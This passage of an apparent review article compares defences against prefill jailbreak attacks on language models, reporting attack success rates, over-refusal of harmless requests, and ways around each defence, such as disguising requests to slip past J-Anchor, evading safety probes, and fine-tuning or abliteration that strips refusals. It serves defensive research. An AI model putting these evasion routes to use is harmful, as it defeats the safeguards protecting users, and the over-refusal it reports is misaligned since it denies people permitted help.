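| Falcon-7B | 87% | 28% | 0.2% | 70% | 40% | 18% |
| Llama-2-13B | 18% | 21% | 0.8% | 31% | 23% | 21% |
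| Vicuna-7B | 93% | 94% | 15% | 68% | 67% | 63% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 93% | 63% | 75% | 78% | 72% |

Examples of plain refusals gave three of these models little protection. They show how to begin a reply, but the attacker has already written the beginning. The "however" examples show how to switch to refusing partway through a reply, which is what the model needs to do.

The "however" examples nearly stopped the attack on two of the models on AdvBench, but had little effect on Vicuna and Mistral on SorryBench. Xue and colleagues say the defence's success often depends on how closely the examples resemble the request, which could explain the difference. Increasing the number of examples from two to 16 made the defence more effective, with most of the improvement achieved by eight.

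The defence also weakened when the attacker changed the prompt in addition to prefilling the response. On Vicuna-7B, the "however" examples held the success rate of prefill attacks to 10% on a third set of requests. When the attacker added one of three older jailbreak prompts, the rate rose to between 72% and 78%. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0% to between 30% and 59%.

The examples also made most of the models refuse harmless requests, and larger models were no better at avoiding this. A few examples seem to teach a model to refuse in general, but not when to refuse.

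### Any-Depth Alignment

A provider that runs the model can also examine its internal state. Any-Depth Alignment relies on the finding that this state distinguishes harmful replies most clearly at the markers that open an assistant turn. In the version that Yang and colleagues tested, the software inserts those markers after every 25 tokens of the reply, as if the model were about to start a new one, and checks the internal state for a sign of refusal. If it finds one, it stops the reply.

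The method has two variants. The keyword variant lets the model write a few words after the inserted markers and searches those words for refusal phrases, which requires no training. The probe variant reads the model's internal state at the markers, using a simple classifier trained on labelled safety data. Neither variant changes the model's parameters.

Both variants give the model another chance to refuse at the start of a turn, much as a blank user message after the prefill does.

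### J-Anchor

J-Anchor, which Yang and colleagues designed, corrects the internal state instead of stopping the reply. It uses the refusal and harmfulness signals described earlier, which they measure in standard deviations above the average for harmless requests. The method has four steps:

1. The software reads both signals at the marker that names the assistant, just before the prefill. Yang and colleagues call this position the anchor. A language model processes text from left to right, so nothing in the prefill can affect the reading.
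2. It combines the two signals into a score for the request. If the score is 0.75 or lower, the defence stays off and the model runs normally.
3. If the score is higher, the software sets a target for the refusal signal. The target is the larger of the two anchor readings, multiplied by a fixed strength of 2 or 3, depending on the model.
4. While the model reads the prefill, the software pushes the refusal signal up wherever it is below the target. Once the model is writing its own text, the software steps in only if the signal falls below its anchor reading.

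Suppose the refusal signal is 2 at the anchor, the harmfulness signal is 1.5 and the strength is 3, which makes the target 6. If the refusal signal falls to 0.5 during the prefill, the software pushes it up by about 5.5. Later, while the model writes, the software leaves a reading of 2.5 alone but pushes a reading of 1 back up towards 6. In practice, the software does this separately for several directions in the model's internal state, in layers between 40% and 85% of the way through the model.

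### How well the two methods worked

Yang and colleagues tested both methods on four small models with the stock opening and with deep prefills of 500 tokens. Each figure below is the highest attack success rate across three sets of harmful requests:

| Model | Prefill | No defence | Any-Depth, keywords | Any-Depth, probe | J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stock opening | 65.2% | 9.4% | 0.3% | 3.8% |
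| Llama-3.1-8B | 500 tokens | 90.4% | 14.5% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Stock opening | 89.0% | 1.3% | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 500 tokens | 94.0% | 3.1% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Stock opening | 79.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 500 tokens | 91.7% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Stock opening | 82.0% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 500 tokens | 90.7% | 32.7% | 2.5% | 11.5% |

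On the first three models, J-Anchor cut the success rate of the stock opening from 54–89% to at most 3.8%. With 500-token prefills, at most 2.5% of attacks still worked. On Qwen3-8B, 11.5% of deep prefills still succeeded against J-Anchor on one set of requests, and the probe variant of Any-Depth Alignment did better. The keyword variant was weakest on that model.

Three older methods that also steer a model's internal state towards refusal did much worse than J-Anchor. One adds the same push to every request, and 33% to 56% of stock-opening attacks on Llama still succeeded against it. It also cut the model's score on school-level maths problems from 84% to 4%. With J-Anchor, all four models' maths scores stayed within three percentage points of their undefended scores on two sets of 100 problems.

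### Refusals of harmless requests

A defence that made a model refuse everything would score perfectly against attacks, so Yang and colleagues also counted refusals of harmless requests. They used two sets of harmless questions that sound dangerous, so the refusal rates are higher than an ordinary user would see.

According to the main judge, Any-Depth Alignment had a serious problem. The keyword variant on Llama, and both variants on Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, refused between 38% and 68% of the harmless requests. A second judge put the same cases between 2% and 20%. The table gives both judges' figures for one of the two sets, with the main judge first:

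| Model | No defence | Any-Depth, keywords | Any-Depth, probe | J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% / 7% | 41% / 12% | 8% / 7% | 8% / 7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 12% / 9% | 38% / 19% | 60% / 13% | 16% / 16% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6% / 4% | 48% / 20% | 41% / 5% | 6% / 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4% / 3% | 26% / 12% | 21% / 3% | 6% / 5% |

The judges agree that J-Anchor adds few refusals and that the keyword variant adds many, but they disagree about the probe variant. According to the second judge, it refuses slightly less often than J-Anchor on the last three models.

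The disagreement may come from replies that Any-Depth Alignment cuts off partway. Under the second judge's instructions, a reply is helpful if the model genuinely tried to help, so half an answer could qualify. A user who receives half an answer might agree with the first judge.

J-Anchor's designers also ran the comparison themselves. They used the published probes for Llama and Qwen3-8B but had to train new ones for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, the two models on which the probe variant has its highest refusal rates. I would treat J-Anchor and the probe variant as roughly equal until someone independent compares them.

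None of these harmless requests came with a prefill, so the tests don't show whether either method would interrupt a developer who asks for JSON and prefills the opening brace. J-Anchor should leave such requests alone because the request determines whether it acts, but a provider that keeps prefilling available for these developers would want to check.

### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues proposed adding what ordinary safety training lacks, which is examples of a reply that starts badly and then turns back. To keep the example harmless, imagine a model that has to refuse questions about rivers. An ordinary training example pairs "Name three European rivers" with "I can't help with that." A recovery example is built in three steps:

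1. Take the same request.
2. Start the reply with part of a forbidden answer, such as "Sure, here are three European rivers. The longest of them is".
3. Put the refusal straight after it, and train the model to make the refusal more likely at that point.

The quantity to minimise is −log p(refusal | request, opening), where ordinary refusal training uses −log p(refusal | request).

Training on such examples lowers P(comply | prompt, target opening), the second factor in the earlier equation, so it should help against both prefill and suffix attacks. Qi and colleagues report that recovery training changed the model's behaviour at later tokens as well as the first few, and made it more resistant to prefills, suffix attacks and repeated sampling with different settings.

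In a newer study, *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect more clearly. They trained models mainly to resist abliteration, the weight edit that removes refusals. Their method makes harmful and harmless requests look more alike along the internal direction that abliteration removes, so an attacker has trouble finding that direction. The method also includes recovery training, and they tested it without that part.

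The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and is averaged over replies to prefilled requests. Undefended Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.101. The full method reduced this to 0.022, but without recovery training it reduced the score only to 0.062, so about half the improvement depended on the recovery examples. Removing the part aimed at abliteration from the full method lowered the score further, to 0.010, so that part did not provide the protection against prefills.

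Recovery training also reduced harm after abliteration, though this was not Brugere and colleagues' main aim. Average harm after standard abliteration was 0.270 without recovery training and 0.052 with the full method. If a model has learned to refuse in more than one situation, its refusals may be harder to disable with a single edit.

Recovery training still has the limit mentioned earlier, that it helps less when the harmful passage comes later in the reply.

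### Circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and dual-objective alignment

Other training methods target the model's internal state or the harmful answer itself, and don't depend on a list of bad openings.

**Circuit breakers**, which Andy Zou and other researchers introduced in 2024, train a model so that harmful content no longer produces the internal state it used to. In principle this works well against prefill attacks, because it stops the model from continuing a harmful answer no matter who wrote the opening.

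**Latent adversarial training** searches for changes to the model's internal state that push it towards a harmful answer, and trains the model to refuse while those changes are applied. A prefill also shifts the internal state towards compliance, so this training might help against prefill attacks too.

Brugere and colleagues compared both with their own method on Qwen2.5-7B, along with three defences against weight edits or harmful retraining. Harm is again a score from 0 to 1. A reply counts as direct if it genuinely tries to answer the request:

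| Defence | Harm under prefill | Coherent replies | Direct replies | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.101 | 99% | 99% | 5% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.098 | 99% | 99% | 5% |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.002 | 87% | 83% | 8% |
| INSEP | 0.022 | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Booster | 0.200 | 99% | 98% | 5% |
| ART | 0.302 | 98% | 97% | 6% |
| ReFAT | 0.528 | 99% | 99% | 4% |

Circuit breakers appear useless here, most likely because training with the published settings hardly changed this model. It scored almost the same as the undefended model on every measure in the study, including four kinds of weight edit. When Brugere and colleagues searched for better settings, the method's overall score rose from 0.46 to 0.76, but they don't give a separate prefill result for the improved version. Circuit breakers did change Mistral-7B, reducing average harm to 0.011, but only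 62% of its replies were coherent.

Latent adversarial training had the lowest harm score in the table, but it somewhat reduced the quality of the replies. The reduction was much greater on Llama-3.2-1B, which refused 86% of harmless requests. Ranking the defences by harm alone would have put it first on both models.

Prefill attacks succeeded more often against models defended with Booster, ART or ReFAT than against the undefended model. ReFAT and ART train a model to keep refusing after someone has removed its refusal direction, and Booster protects against harmful retraining. None of the three includes training against prefills. The study doesn't establish why they made prefill attacks more successful, but a developer who adds a defence against one attack needs to test the model against the others again.

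**Dual-objective alignment**, from Xuandong Zhao and others in 2025, trains the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. It also uses unlearning to make the harmful answer itself less likely, which provides a second safeguard if the model fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues report better resistance to prefills, suffixes and attacks spread over several messages. The comparison by Brugere and colleagues doesn't include this defence, so it has no figure comparable to those in the table.

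### Tests with a single opening

Yang and colleagues used the same stock sentence for every short prefill, and the FAR.AI results suggest that this is a weak test. The deep prefills partly address this weakness because each was specific to its request, but they all came from one model with one set of instructions.

INSEP is an example of better practice. Brugere and colleagues trained on 86 openings, from formal to terse, including numbered steps, headings and blocks of code. At each training step, they drew a random opening for each harmful request. They then tested with openings and requests that were not in the training data. They repeated the training three times and averaged the results, which makes a lucky run less likely to mislead.

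The test was still fairly easy. It used only two kinds of opening: a statement of agreement followed by a line break, and a heading made from the request. The training openings also included headings, so the second kind was not entirely new to the model. The attack was also weak. The undefended Qwen model scored only 0.101, which left little room to tell good defences apart. The 23 strategies from the FAR.AI study would make a harder test.

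### Attackers who know about the defence

Few of these studies test whether an attacker who knows how a defence works can get around it. Xue and colleagues came closest when they combined prefills with older jailbreak prompts, which made their defence much less effective.

J-Anchor decides whether to act before the model reads the prefill, so a request that seems harmless at that point would leave the defence off for the whole reply. An attacker could exploit this by disguising the request, as ReNeLLM does, and then prefilling an agreement to it. That combination was the strongest attack on closed models in the tests by Li and colleagues, but Yang and colleagues didn't test it against J-Anchor. Any-Depth Alignment might work better against it because it keeps checking during the reply, and a disguised request can still lead to openly harmful text.

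The probe variant has a different weakness. Brugere and colleagues cite evidence that an attacker can reshape a model's internal state so that a classifier no longer detects the harm, while the model behaves as before. This would be harder for a caller who can only write text than for someone with access to the weights, but a long prefill lets the caller control a lot of text.

For a hosted service, a defence can arguably be useful without stopping every expert. Most prefill attacks take a few lines of code and no skill. If attackers have to design something new for each model, the provider gains time and has more failed attempts to notice. But the success rates of 0% to 4% describe attackers who don't know that the defence exists.

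### What someone with the weights can undo

Any-Depth Alignment and J-Anchor are extra software around the model, so someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. That person can also leave out filters and example conversations.

A defence trained into a model stays in its weights, but further training can remove it. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers, six parameter updates raised the attack success rate to 87.9%.

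That model had only ordinary safety training. Brugere and colleagues ran a similar test on seven defences, with 100 updates to Llama-3.2-1B. The undefended model ended with a harm score of 0.727, and the defended ones scored between 0.705 and 0.790. INSEP scored 0.717, so it had lost almost all its benefit. INSEP did resist weight edits on the same model, where its worst score was 0.146 compared with 0.832 for the undefended model, but an attacker who can edit the weights can also retrain them.

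Recovery training still protects an open-weight model that someone else hosts. A caller who can write the start of the reply but can't change the parameters has no way to retrain the model or switch off any monitoring the host has added.
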